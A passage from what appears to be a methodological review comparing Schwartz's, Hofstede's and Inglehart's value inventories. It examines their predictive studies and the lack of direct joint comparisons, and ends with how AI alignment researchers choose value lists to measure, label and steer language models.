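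Witte and colleagues also claim that averaging reduces the two dimensions of the circle to one. This is hard to reconcile with the test by Fischer and colleagues, in which the map of national averages still resembled the map of individuals. Witte and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that an average hides how mixed a country is. Finland had the largest share of universalism types in the survey, yet two-thirds of Finns belonged to another type or to none.

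## Which inventory predicts behaviour and social outcomes best?

No study has yet shown that one of the three frameworks predicts best in general. In comparisons of individuals, Schwartz's inventory mostly predicts best, but the broadest of these comparisons left out Hofstede and Inglehart. In comparisons of countries, the best predictor varies with the outcome. Many of these comparisons are hard to interpret because an inventory also tends to predict well when its questions resemble the outcome.

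### Seven inventories, three of them analysed

In 2018 Hanel and colleagues tried to find out which of seven value inventories best predicts behaviour. They recruited 271 psychology undergraduates at Cardiff University, who completed all the questionnaires online in exchange for course credit. Before the main analysis, the researchers dropped four of the seven:

| Inventory | What it measures | Reason for dropping it |
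|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's Values Survey Module | Six dimensions of national culture | Highest alpha 0.29 |
| Inglehart's items | Materialism versus postmaterialism | The two parts correlated at only 0.36 |
| Study of Values | Six types of person, such as theoretical, economic and religious | Highest alpha 0.26 |
| Rokeach's survey | 36 values, ranked in two lists | Multicollinearity |

Multicollinearity means that predictors overlap so much that a regression cannot separate their effects. Ranking guarantees some of it, since the ranks in a list of 18 values always add up to 171, so any 17 of them determine the last. (In their abstract, Hanel and colleagues give low reliability as the reason for Rokeach's survey too.)

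Hanel and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used the CVSCALE, which Yoo and colleagues developed to measure Hofstede's dimensions in individuals, instead of his country-level module. The decision to drop Inglehart's items was closer. Their two parts correlated at 0.36, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.53 if the parts have equal variance, and the researchers kept another scale with an alpha of 0.56.

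Low reliability also does not prove that a measure predicts badly. Suppose an index has two unrelated items that each correlate at 0.4 with some behaviour. Its alpha is 0, but the sum of the items correlates with the behaviour at 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, similarly object to judging a measure only by how well its items agree with each other, and put more weight on its links to other variables. By that standard, Hanel and colleagues should have kept the less reliable scales in the comparison, even if they predicted worse.

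### Gouveia's values and Social Value Orientation

Apart from Schwartz's PVQ-RR, two inventories remained. The Basic Value Survey measures the values in a theory by the psychologist Valdiney Gouveia, who starts from what values do for people. In his view they guide actions, towards personal, social or more general "central" goals, and they express needs, either for survival or for thriving. Combining three kinds of goal with two kinds of need gives six groups of values:

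| | Personal goals | Central goals | Social goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving | Excitement: emotion, pleasure, sexuality | Suprapersonal: beauty, knowledge, maturity | Interactive: affection, belonging, support |
| Survival | Promotion: power, prestige, success | Existence: health, stability, survival | Normative: obedience, religiosity, tradition |

Respondents rate each of the 18 values in Gouveia's inventory from 1 to 7. Schwartz has argued that Gouveia's theory is not distinct from his own, and the Cardiff data partly support him. Gouveia's normative values correlated at 0.71 with Schwartz's tradition, and his promotion values correlated at 0.54 to 0.59 with Schwartz's achievement and two kinds of power. The main gap is that Gouveia's theory has no explicit equivalent of Schwartz's self-direction.

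Social Value Orientation comes from research on games in which people's interests partly conflict. Respondents divide points between themselves and a stranger nine times, choosing from three options each time. In an invented example, the options are 500 points each, 560 for oneself and 300 for the stranger, or 500 for oneself and 100 for the stranger. A prosocial person picks the equal split, an individualist picks the 560 points, and a competitive person picks the last option because it gives the largest lead over the stranger. Anyone who makes the same kind of choice at least six times counts as that type. Only seven students were competitive, so the researchers merged them with the individualists.

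### Which inventory added most

The students also completed three questionnaires about their behaviour and mental health. One covered how often they had done things such as giving money to charity, another covered environmental habits such as turning off unused lights, and the third covered problems such as losing sleep over worry. Hanel and colleagues excluded 22 students whose choices in the points task fitted no type and 13 with missing answers, which left 236 for the regressions.

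The researchers used hierarchical regression, which adds predictors in stages. They first entered all the values from one inventory and recorded how much of the variance in an outcome these explained (R²). They then added a second inventory and checked whether R² rose. If it did, the second inventory contained relevant information that the first lacked. They ran the analysis with the inventories in every possible order, because any variance that inventories explain in common is attributed to the one entered first.

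More predictors always raise R², even if they are meaningless. With 236 people, 19 random predictors would account for about 8 percent of the variance by chance, and six would account for less than 3 percent. Hanel and colleagues therefore used adjusted R², which corrects for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *p* − 1),

where *n* is the number of people and *p* the number of predictors. The table gives adjusted R² for each inventory on its own and for all three together.

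| Outcome | PVQ-RR (19 values) | Gouveia (6 values) | Social Value Orientation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | 0.14 | 0.06 | Under 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Mental health | 0.16 | 0.03 | Under 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Environmental behaviour | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

For environmental behaviour, adding the PVQ-RR to Gouveia's values raised the figure from 0.08 to 0.24. Adding Gouveia's values to the PVQ-RR raised it only from 0.23 to 0.24, and this increase was not significant. The PVQ-RR thus covered nearly everything in Gouveia's survey that was relevant to this outcome, along with much that Gouveia's survey missed. The results for the other two outcomes were similar.

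In a second round of regressions, the researchers entered only the values that had individually correlated with the outcome. This time, Gouveia's suprapersonal values slightly improved on the PVQ-RR's prediction of prosocial behaviour, and Social Value Orientation slightly improved on its prediction of environmental behaviour.

Hanel and colleagues had expected Social Value Orientation to be the best predictor of prosocial behaviour, since sharing points is a kind of prosocial behaviour. But the students it classed as prosocial averaged 2.70 on the five-point scale, and the others averaged 2.68. They point out that the task never lets people give the stranger more than they keep, so it may measure a preference for equality rather than generosity.

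### How far the result goes

Hanel and colleagues conclude that the PVQ-RR best predicted all three outcomes, which is true of the inventories they analysed. They did not include Hofstede's or Inglehart's measures in any regression, so the study does not show that Schwartz's measure predicts outcomes better than theirs. The sample was also narrow, since 212 of the 236 students were women and the average age was about 20.

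Overlapping questions help explain the strongest result. Universalism–nature, one of the 19 values, correlated at 0.48 with environmental behaviour, which corresponds to 23 percent of the variance, as much as all 19 values together accounted for after the adjustment. One of its items describes someone who finds it important to care for nature, while Gouveia's survey has no item on nature. Among the other 18 Schwartz values, the highest correlation with environmental behaviour was 0.22, lower than the 0.26 for Gouveia's suprapersonal values. Most of Schwartz's lead on this outcome may therefore come from the three items that measure universalism–nature.

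This isn't circular, since someone can care about nature and still leave the lights on. Knowing that a specific value predicts specific behaviour is also useful, but it doesn't show that Schwartz's theory as a whole is better than Gouveia's. Hanel and colleagues suggest that the PVQ-RR may have done well because its portraits describe people in terms close to behaviour. They also cite an earlier study by Lima in which Gouveia's values correlated slightly more strongly with intentions and reported behaviour than Schwartz's did.

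The students reported all three outcomes themselves, so those who like to look good could have overstated both their universalism and their good deeds. The prosocial scale also seems to mix several motives. Students who had helped a stranger push a car tended to value dominance (a correlation of 0.25), possibly because helping can bring status.

The mental health result is harder to interpret. High scores on that questionnaire mean poor mental health, and face was the value that correlated most strongly with these scores (0.27). Students who cared more about their public image therefore tended to report more problems. But Hanel and colleagues discuss the correlation as if these students had reported fewer, and suggest that they may have been hiding problems.

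### Schwartz against Inglehart

Beckers and colleagues entered Schwartz's and Inglehart's value measures into the same regressions to predict attitudes rather than behaviour, using their online survey of 762 Germans. Their baseline already included age, gender, education, religiosity and political orientation. For some attitudes it also included other controls, such as contact with immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points of explained variance each value measure added to that baseline.

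| Attitude | Baseline | Postmaterialism | Welzel's self-expression scale | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenophobia | 31.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 27.1 |
| Assisted dying and similar end-of-life issues | 22.1 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Casual sex and prostitution | 19.7 | 0.5 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Infidelity | 8.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Premarital and gay sex | 19.7 | 0.8 | Not tested | 11.7 |

Schwartz's values predicted the five attitudes best overall, and postmaterialism added little to the prediction of any of them. Welzel's scale did better than Schwartz's values on end-of-life issues and about equally well on casual sex. Beckers and colleagues did not use Welzel's scale for the last attitude because the scale and the measure of that attitude contained the same question about homosexuality. The scale also asks about abortion, but removing that question hardly changed the result for end-of-life issues.

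The comparison favoured Schwartz's values in some ways. The researchers entered them as three predictors (openness, conservation and self-transcendence) and used a statistical model that removes random error from them. They entered postmaterialism and self-expression as one total each, without removing the error, which weakens their links to everything else. The much stronger link between Schwartz's values and xenophobia may also reflect overlap, because universalism includes tolerance of all people. These advantages make it uncertain how much better Schwartz's values predict attitudes, but they probably don't explain why postmaterialism added almost nothing to the prediction of four of the five attitudes.

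Datler, Jagodzinski and Schmidt (2013), in *Two theories on the test bench*, compared Inglehart's and Schwartz's theories at the individual level, using World Values Survey and European survey data, and their results were more favourable to Inglehart. According to Hanel and colleagues' summary, Inglehart's measure was less internally consistent than Schwartz's ten values and captured its intended concepts less well, but it more consistently predicted outcomes such as openness to immigration, church attendance and life satisfaction.

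These findings are compatible, because a measure that combines religion, happiness, trust and tolerance will be both less coherent than one restricted to goals and related to more things. Inglehart's questions about God and happiness almost guarantee a link to church attendance and life satisfaction, so his success on those two outcomes is weak evidence that he measures values better. Openness to immigration is a fairer test, but the result for it seems to conflict with Beckers and colleagues' result for xenophobia. One difference is that they tested the postmaterialism index and Welzel's scale instead of Inglehart's two dimensions.

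### Trade and spending

Researchers who compare countries often calculate a cultural distance between them and test whether it reduces trade. The reasoning is that people find it easier to understand and trust partners who share their values. The usual formula, by Kogut and Singh, averages the squared differences between two countries over all *k* dimensions:

distance = (1/*k*) × Σ (*a* − *b*)² / *V*,

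where *a* and *b* are the two countries' scores on a dimension and *V* is the variance of that dimension across countries. Dividing by *V* keeps a dimension with widely spread scores from dominating the total.

In *Are Hofstede's and Schwartz's value frameworks congruent?* (2007), Ng, Lee and Soutar calculated cultural distances for 23 countries, once from Hofstede's four original dimensions and once from Schwartz's country-level values. The two sets of distances did not agree well. Countries that were further apart on either measure traded less, but the relationship was statistically significant only for Schwartz's.

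Ng and colleagues suggest that Schwartz's values may therefore matter more for trade, but one significant correlation and one non-significant one do not establish this. The researchers would have needed to test the difference between the two. With 23 cases, for instance, a correlation of −0.43 is significant and one of −0.39 is not, although they are almost the same.

Ng and Lim repeated the comparison in *Are Hofstede’s and Schwartz’s values frameworks equally predictive across contexts?* (2019). By then, 52 countries had scores in both frameworks. They used data on trade in 2015 between four of these countries (Malaysia, Hong Kong, Mexico and Thailand) and each of the other 51, which gave 204 pairs. They tested each dimension separately and controlled for geographic distance and differences in income per head.

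In Ng and Lim's study, none of Hofstede's six dimensions predicted Malaysia's trade. Distance on Schwartz's hierarchy versus egalitarianism dimension did, with a standardized coefficient of −0.19, but only for trade in one direction, which is listed as imports in the paper's text and exports in its table. Adding this distance raised the adjusted R² from 0.05 to 0.08. Ng and Lim did not control for the size of each economy, although Malaysia will trade more with a large economy than with a small one that has the same values. This small effect is the best evidence that Schwartz's inventory predicts trade better than Hofstede's.

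They also compared how well the frameworks predict consumption and public spending from 2011 to 2015, beyond what income per head predicts. The figures are adjusted R².

| Outcome | Countries | Income only | With Hofstede | With Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 52 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Mobile phone subscriptions | 52 | Not significant | 0.08 | No significant dimension |
| Households with a computer | 52 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
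| Physicians per 1,000 people | 46 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Education spending | 48 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Military spending | 51 | Not significant | No significant dimension | 0.14 |
| Research spending | 51 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Ng and Lim recommend Hofstede for studies of personal consumption and Schwartz for studies of government spending, based on how many outcomes each framework predicted. Schwartz's dimensions predicted government spending on education, research and the military. Hofstede's predicted only education and research spending, but accounted for considerably more of the variance in both. The recommendation to use Schwartz for government spending therefore depends on the military result.

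Hofstede's framework also had more chances to produce a significant predictor. Ng and Lim used stepwise regression, in which the software adds whichever dimension improves the prediction most, as long as the improvement is significant. If no dimension had a real link to an outcome, the chance that at least one would pass a 5 percent test would be about 26 percent with six independent candidates and 14 percent with three.

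Some of the explanations also came after the results. Ng and Lim had expected people in countries low in uncertainty avoidance to adopt computers more readily, because they are open to new products. They found the opposite, and explained that people who dislike uncertainty want more information. If the dimension's definition can explain either result, the correlation is weak evidence that the dimension measures what its name suggests.

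### Peace and corruption

Basabe and Valencia compared how all three frameworks relate to the peacefulness of societies. They measured peacefulness with four factors that Joseph de Rivera had derived from national statistics in an earlier study of more than 70 countries. The last column of the table follows de Rivera and Páez's summary in *Emotional Climate, Human Security, and Cultures of Peace* (2007).

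| Factor | Examples of indicators | Related values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal development | Democracy, press freedom, life expectancy, income | Hofstede's individualism and low power distance |
| Violent inequality | Income inequality, homicide | Low scores on Schwartz's harmony |
| State use of violence | Military threats, military spending | Low scores on Schwartz's harmony |
| Nurturance | Education spending, acceptance of refugees, women in parliament | Hofstede's individualism and low power distance |

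Hanel and colleagues report that the three frameworks were related to peacefulness about equally strongly overall. The table shows that Hofstede's and Schwartz's dimensions were related to different parts of peacefulness, so a researcher who chose one framework by its overall strength could miss what the other captures. The link between Hofstede's dimensions and liberal development is less informative than their link to nurturance, because liberal development includes income and life expectancy, and individualist countries tend to be rich. De Rivera found that nurturance, by contrast, was independent of development.

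Two findings on harmony count against Minkov and Kaasa's complaint that mastery versus harmony predicts little. In Basabe and Valencia's data, countries that scored low on harmony were more violent. In Ng and Lim's, countries nearer the mastery pole spent more on their militaries (the coefficient for harmony was −0.41). The findings are not fully independent, because Basabe and Valencia's factor for state violence includes military spending, but they suggest that the dimension contains information that Hofstede's dimensions lack.

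Corruption gives harmony a less flattering role. Yeganeh (2014), in *Culture and corruption*, applied all three frameworks to perceived corruption in a large number of countries and controlled for social and economic development. These dimensions were associated with more corruption:

- Hofstede: high power distance, high uncertainty avoidance, masculinity and collectivism.
- Schwartz: embeddedness and harmony.
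- Inglehart: survival and traditional values.

Schwartz's hierarchy is not on Yeganeh's list, although it is usually matched with Hofstede's power distance. This is another reason to doubt that the two are interchangeable.

Fog's first factor draws on many of the same dimensions and is also related to corruption, so all three frameworks could predict corruption without any of them improving on the prediction from the others. Yeganeh aimed to combine the frameworks in one model, not to rank them. To rank them, a researcher would have to enter one framework's scores first and test how much each of the others improves the prediction, as Hanel and colleagues did with their students.

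## Why have the inventories so rarely been compared directly?

The three frameworks have been compared a number of times, but most comparisons correlate published country scores that came from different people, often in different decades. Studies that give the same people more than one inventory are scarce, and few of them cover more than two. Hanel and colleagues called the evidence sparse in 2018, and little has changed since.

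### Counting the comparisons

When Beckers and colleagues gave Schwartz's and Inglehart's measures to the same Germans in 2010, they cited only two earlier studies that had related the two among individuals. Wilson (2005) had surveyed students with the SVS and the postmaterialism index. Welzel (2010) had used the ten Schwartz portraits in the World Values Survey, but dropped tradition and hedonism because they did not fit his simplified version of Schwartz's theory. In his data, self-expression was associated with altruistic and individualist values only in countries where average self-expression was high, a pattern that a survey of one country cannot reveal.

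*Beyond National Averages* (2025) seems to be the newest joint study as of 2026. In it, 595 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks, completed the SVS and two questionnaires that measure Hofstede's six dimensions in individuals. Most lived in the United States. The analysis sorted the respondents into seven types by their Schwartz scores and six by their Hofstede scores, then cross-tabulated the two sets of types. The types differed mainly in attitudes to hierarchy and power. The study was exploratory and did not test how well either inventory predicts anything. It also scored individuals on Schwartz's seven orientations, which he designed for countries.

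The table includes these studies, others cited in reviews, and several newer ones. The counts are minimums, and a study that covers both levels appears in both columns.

| Frameworks | Country level | Individual level |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstede and Schwartz | 7: Schwartz; Gouveia and Ros; Steenkamp; Smith, Peterson and Schwartz; Ng and colleagues; Ng and Lim; Minkov and Kaasa | 1: *Beyond National Averages* |
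| Schwartz and Inglehart | 5: Schwartz; Inglehart; Rudnev; Dobewall and Strack; Dobewall and Rudnev | 6: Wilson; Welzel; Beckers and colleagues; Datler and colleagues; Dobewall and Strack; Dobewall and Rudnev |
| Hofstede and Inglehart | 2: Beugelsdijk and Welzel; Kaasa and Minkov | None |
| All three | 8: Inglehart and Oyserman; Basabe and Ros; Basabe and Valencia; Yeganeh on corruption; Fog (twice); Akaliyski and colleagues; *Elements of Schwartz’s Model in the WVS* | None |

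Hanel and colleagues came closest to comparing all three frameworks directly. The students in their study answered questionnaires from each, but the main analysis did not include Hofstede's or Inglehart's.

Country-level studies cannot replace the missing individual-level ones. Autonomy and self-expression correlate at 0.6 to 0.8 across countries, but when Beckers and colleagues surveyed Germans, no Schwartz value correlated with postmaterialism or self-expression at more than 0.4, which means at most 16 percent shared variance. They concluded that researchers cannot substitute one measure for another without losing information.

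### Why there are so few

Researchers tend to use the inventory that is customary in their discipline, along with the surveys that contain it. The European Social Survey carries Schwartz's portraits, while the World Values Survey and European Values Study carry Inglehart's questions. According to Beckers and colleagues, most comparisons used country averages because the two scales were not in the same surveys. The World Values Survey partly solved this problem in 2005 by adding ten portraits, one for each of Schwartz's values, and several of the individual-level studies in the table rely on them. But a single portrait per value is a reduced version of his inventory. In 2013, 36 years after Inglehart's first book on postmaterialism, Datler and colleagues still described their study as a first step towards a systematic comparison.

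The level of analysis is a harder problem. The VSM puts Hofstede's framework at a disadvantage in any study of individuals. Hanel and colleagues could have used the CVSCALE instead, which has 26 items and alphas between 0.74 and 0.91, but its questions are not Hofstede's. To measure masculinity, for instance, respondents say whether a professional career matters more for men than for women. Hofstede's index came from work goals, and Minkov found that it does not predict gender egalitarianism. If the CVSCALE performed worse than the PVQ, a defender of Hofstede could fairly reply that his dimensions had not been tested.

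Researchers who use published country scores avoid that problem, but the original datasets cover different countries and decades. Gouveia and Ros compared Hofstede's scores with Schwartz's in only 20 countries, and Ng and colleagues in only 23. Later surveys have added countries, but they cannot provide PVQ responses from IBM's employees of 1970.

Questionnaire length also discourages joint studies. Five of the seven inventories that Hanel and colleagues used contain 144 items between them, and the three outcome scales added another 44. They left out other inventories, such as the List of Values and several measures of work values, because they feared that tired students would answer less reliably. In *Beyond National Averages*, fewer than 40 percent of the more than 1,500 initial responses passed the checks for missing answers, rushing, repetitive answering and inattention. Length is probably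 not the only cause of these exclusions, since careless answers are common on paid online platforms.

Respondent fatigue is a good reason not to combine seven inventories, but a weaker reason not to combine three. The PVQ-RR has 57 items and usually takes four to eight minutes. Adding the VSM's 24 value questions, the CVSCALE, a six-item indulgence scale and Inglehart's ten indicators brings the total to 123 items, which would take about 9 to 17 minutes at the same pace.

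Finally, there are too many instruments to compare them all. *Half a Century of Measuring Culture* (Taras, Rowney and Steel, 2009) examined 121, which could be paired in 7,260 ways. The instruments are less varied than their number implies, because most stay close to Hofstede's model and more than two thirds include something like his individualism dimension. Still, the number suggests that researchers have found it more rewarding to build a new instrument than to test two old ones against each other.

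### Kaasa's case against empirical contests

Some researchers doubt that more data would help. When Kaasa proposed her system of rings, she argued that empirical comparisons cannot conclusively show which dimensions best explain outcomes, because the available studies differ in their countries, types of respondents, periods, questions and modes of measurement.

This is a fair description of the published scores. If Hofstede's individualism predicts some outcome better than Schwartz's autonomy does, the reason may be that IBM employees differ from schoolteachers. But the argument would not apply to a new study in which the same people answered all the inventories in one sitting. The countries, respondents and period would be identical, and the researchers could keep the mode of measurement nearly the same.

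Only the difference in questions remains, and it limits what a comparison can show. An inventory may predict an outcome less well because its theory is wrong or because its questions are bad. Kaasa similarly says that Hofstede's measure of uncertainty avoidance has failed but that the ideas behind it may still matter. Joint data can therefore help someone choose the questionnaire that better predicts an outcome, but they cannot by themselves refute a theory.

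Kaasa also thinks it pointless to look for a single best set of dimensions, since dimensions are tools that researchers make. That is a reason to expect different sets to predict different outcomes best, as the predictive studies have found, but researchers can still test which set predicts a given outcome better. She recommends using only one set at a time, because similar dimensions in one regression obscure each other's effects. This advice is less helpful, because researchers who always followed it would never learn whether a second framework adds anything to the first. They can deal with the overlap by entering each framework as a block and looking at the total variance explained, as Hanel and colleagues did. Kaasa ends by calling for a large new survey that covers the ideas in all three frameworks.

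### A cross-test in Mannheim

A survey in Mannheim, Germany, is an example of how to compare the inventories fairly. In November 2016, researchers sent a questionnaire on crime prevention to a random sample of 9,998 residents aged 14 and over, and 3,272 returned it. The questionnaire included both the 21-item PVQ and the Individual Reflexive Value Scale (IRVS), which sociologists and criminologists use. The IRVS derives from an inventory that the sociologist Helmut Klages and a colleague developed to broaden Inglehart's contrast between materialism and postmaterialism.

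The two questionnaires come with different theories and different statistics. Schwartz looks for his circle with multidimensional scaling. Klages expected three largely independent dimensions (security and convention, creativity and engagement, hedonism and materialism) and looked for them with factor analysis. On his view a person can be high on all three, and he regarded people who combine old and new values in this way as an important discovery. The researchers analysed both questionnaires with both methods:

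| | Multidimensional scaling | Factor analysis |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ | The predicted circle | Klages's three dimensions; with four factors, the four poles of Schwartz's axes |
| IRVS | Almost the same circle | Similar but unstable factors, with religion forming one of its own |

The IRVS fitted Schwartz's circle better than it fitted the dimensions of its own tradition, although the researchers had thought it obvious that each questionnaire would suit its own theory best. By the usual criteria, three factors were too few for either questionnaire.

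When the researchers put both sets of values on one map, most values with the same name lay close together, but the two versions of conformity, tradition and security were further apart. The IRVS version of security lay closer to benevolence and universalism. It asks about security in general and about health, while the PVQ asks about safe surroundings and protection by the state. Peace of mind, an IRVS value that Schwartz's list lacks, fitted into the circle, while religion fitted only partly.

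The test was not quite neutral, because experts first had to assign each IRVS item to a value, mostly from Schwartz's list. The researchers dropped four of the 37 items because the experts disagreed about them, and those may have been the items that fitted Schwartz's theory worst. Multidimensional scaling is also the more lenient statistical method. The study compared the structure of the two questionnaires, not how well they predict behaviour. Still, its two-by-two design separates the effect of the questions from that of the statistical method, which no comparison of Schwartz with Hofstede or Inglehart has done as systematically.

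### A ranking without new data

*Hofstede, GLOBE, Schwartz and Inglehart's cultural dimensions* (Yeganeh, 2025) assesses the four frameworks by analysing their concepts. Yeganeh concludes that Schwartz's and Inglehart's dimensions are conceptually superior, although business researchers mostly use Hofstede's and GLOBE's. He finds uncertainty avoidance and indulgence ambiguous, and thinks that GLOBE's institutional collectivism, humane orientation and assertiveness overlap with other concepts and have limited use. He praises Schwartz for rigour and Inglehart for data that track cultural change.

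A review of this kind can identify vague definitions, and its assessment of uncertainty avoidance agrees with Minkov's data. But it cannot establish that scores from a clearer framework predict more. Hofstede's dimensions, despite any conceptual faults, explained considerably more of the variation in education spending than Schwartz's did. Inglehart's high ranking is also debatable on conceptual grounds, because his survival versus self-expression axis mixes one clear value with happiness, trust and signing petitions. The Mannheim result is another reason for caution, because the conclusion that seemed obvious from the theories was half wrong.

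### What a decisive study would need

Every participant would answer the PVQ-RR, Inglehart's ten indicators and two measures of Hofstede's dimensions. The VSM would be used to compare countries, and the CVSCALE with an indulgence scale to compare individuals. Adding Minkov's revised questions would be sensible, because a poor result for the VSM alone would be little evidence about individualism itself. The inventories should be presented in random order, as they were in Cardiff, so that fatigue does not always affect answers to the same one.

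Small samples can't reliably show which of two similar predictors is stronger. Suppose one value score correlates with some behaviour at 0.20, another at 0.15, and the two scores with each other at 0.40. Researchers would need about 3,600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level. With the 236 students in Hanel and colleagues' regressions, the chance would be about 11 percent. Nationally representative samples of 1,000 people would be ample if researchers combined several countries.

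*Number of countries.* It is much harder to settle which inventory better predicts an outcome at the country level. For example, two country scores might correlate at 0.70 with each other, while one correlates at 0.60 with the outcome and the other at 0.40, which is a large difference.

| Countries | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|
| 23 (Ng and colleagues' trade study) | 28% |
| 52 (Ng and Lim's largest comparisons) | 58% |
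| 85 | 80% |

Even 85 countries may be too few, because the calculation treats neighbouring countries as independent. A study of 20 or 30 countries could show which inventory works better for individuals without showing which works better for nations.

The researchers should publish their outcomes and predictions before collecting data, ideally in collaboration with supporters of each framework. Each group of supporters could nominate some outcomes, such as staff turnover, voting and donations, and records would be better evidence than respondents' own reports. No outcome should repeat a question from an inventory, such as Inglehart's item on petitions. Because 19 values can fit the data by chance more easily than two dimensions can, the researchers should estimate the weights in one half of the sample and test the predictions in the other.

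Metric invariance would be enough to compare the inventories at the individual level. Comparing them at the country level requires scalar invariance, and the researchers should expect the PVQ-RR to fail that test again. They could run the country-level comparison with all items and then with only those that work most alike across countries, and conclude that one inventory is better only if both analyses give the same result. They should also repeat the analysis with and without centring, since Schwartz's supporters and Minkov's disagree about whether to use centred scores.

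## Which value inventories have AI researchers chosen, and for what reasons?

Nobody has run the joint study that would show which inventory works best, so AI researchers have had to choose without it. Most of those who need a list of values work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want or think right. They usually choose Schwartz's list, and whether that is a good choice depends on what they want to use it for.

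### Three jobs for a list of values

In alignment research, a list of values can do three jobs:

- Measuring: researchers give a model a questionnaire, or analyse its answers to other questions, to find out which values it leans towards.
- Labelling: they sort training data or a model's outputs by the values these express.
- Setting a target: they state which values a model should act on, and how strongly.

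Researchers can use Inglehart's ten indicators to measure a model's leanings, since a model can answer whether abortion is ever justified. But the indicators make poor labels for text, because they include questions about how happy the respondent is and whether the respondent has signed a petition, which can't be applied to a paragraph of advice about tax returns, for example.

A value label that is useful for classifying requests can be a poor training target. "Information seeking" usefully describes many requests to a chatbot, but it covers a request for bomb-making instructions as well as a request for a recipe. A model trained to serve that value as fully as possible would give helpful answers to both.

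To detect unwanted values in a model, researchers need an inventory that includes them, not just a list of the values the developer wants. For example, if a company wants its model to be honest, kind and fair, a questionnaire limited to those three values could not reveal that the model also favors power.

### How often each framework appears

Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review of research that applies psychological tests to language models, call Schwartz's theory the most widely used value theory. The May 2025 version of their review lists representative studies for each framework:

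| Framework | Studies listed |
|---|---|
| Schwartz | 17 |
| Hofstede's VSM | 5 |
| World Values Survey | 4 |
| GLOBE | 3 |
| Social Value Orientation | 1 |
| Other or custom-made lists | 9 |

The numbers give only a rough ranking, because some studies appear in more than one row and the list is representative, not complete. They probably understate the use of the World Values Survey, because Ye and colleagues discuss GlobalOpinionQA, a test that takes some of its questions from that survey, under attitudes and opinions, which they treat separately from values.

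The review also mainly covers tests of models' values, the first of the three jobs, so Schwartz's lead in the table is weak evidence about which list researchers prefer for labelling data or setting targets.

Hofstede required matched samples from at least two societies, which is a problem for the five studies that used his module, because a model that answers the same questions many times is not a sample of any society.

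### Explained variance as a reason

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Inglehart's axes to test reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. The reward model receives a description of a user and two answers to a question, and has to pick the answer the user would prefer. The researchers therefore needed users whose values they knew.

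One group of AI researchers sorted about 94,000 respondents from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey into four groups by their answers to Inglehart's ten questions. They said they chose this inventory because it has few questions, it covers more than 100 countries, and its two axes explain 70 to 75 percent of the variance between countries.

That last figure applies only to national averages on ten selected indicators, whereas the users in the test are individuals. Ghate and colleagues also describe the two axes as orthogonal, meaning unrelated, but their own groups suggest otherwise:

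| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 41.0% | 12.8% |
| Secular-rational | 17.2% | 29.0% |

Of these people, 70 percent are either traditional and survival-oriented or secular and self-expressive, compared with about 51 percent if the axes were unrelated. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between the two classifications.

The weak justification for the axes does little harm here. Ghate and colleagues used them to pick 18 varied value profiles, but each full profile contains about 200 statements based on a respondent's answers to the whole survey. They combined the profiles with 16 sets of style preferences, such as for short or long answers, to get 288 users. For each of 24 survey statements, they had GPT-4o write a pair of answers that implicitly took opposite sides. They kept only conversations in which a strong model always chose correctly when shown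 just the relevant facts about the user. Human checkers then judged 98.6 percent of the samples for the ten core questions to be valid.

A better reason for the choice, which Ghate and colleagues also give, is that the profiles come from real people and so contain combinations of opinions that a researcher inventing users might not think of. The survey's statements are also concrete. It is easier to write one answer that welcomes immigration and another that opposes it than to write two that differ only in how much they favour stimulation.

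### Cross-cultural tests and the circle as reasons

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) give the most common reasons for choosing Schwartz. They call his theory the most widely adopted contemporary framework, cite the large cross-cultural studies that support it, and point out that his circle shows which values are compatible and which conflict. They also expect values to be more stable than preferences, so a description of someone's values should apply to many requests.

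These are good reasons for using Schwartz's questionnaires to measure people. But ValueFlow is a system for labelling texts and for steering a model towards chosen values, and the cross-cultural studies tested how people rate themselves. In ValueFlow, language models assign the labels:

1. Seven models read a text and vote on which of the four broad groups of values it belongs to.
2. The system accepts a group if at least five models agree or if it leads by at least two votes. Otherwise the models vote again with "neutral" as an extra option.
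3. People decide the cases that remain unresolved.
4. The models repeat the vote within the chosen group, for example moving from self-transcendence to benevolence and then to caring.

Even when a value theory is well tested, researchers still need to check whether different models apply its labels consistently and whether people agree with those labels. Kim and colleagues tested this by having several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, on a scale from −10 to 10. The models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value for 48 percent of the texts. When the models ranked texts against each other instead, that figure fell to 29 percent. The rankings also matched the direction of human labels in an existing dataset 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for the ratings. Ranking is clearly better, but 29 percent is still a high rate of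 disagreement about direction.

ValueFlow also makes little use of Schwartz's circle. It arranges the values as a tree, in which each value would normally sit on one branch, so Kim and colleagues had to list the borderline values (hedonism, face and humility) twice. More importantly, it estimates each value's score separately, so a text that strongly supports power need not score low on universalism. This is reasonable for texts, since a speech can praise both ambition and charity, but it means any other list of clearly defined values could have filled the same role.

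Schwartz's circle would be an advantage if researchers used it to predict how strengthening one value in a model changes its support for others, which they can't do with a plain list of values. For instance, if they steered a model towards power, its support for universalism and benevolence should weaken most, and its support for achievement should grow.

### Converting survey answers into Schwartz's values

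*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 106 language models with about 95,000 people on Schwartz's ten values. The researchers chose Schwartz's theory because it has cross-cultural support and because its values include opposites, which they thought made it balanced. They also wanted the large human sample of the World Values Survey, so they had to convert answers to 242 survey questions into scores for the ten values.

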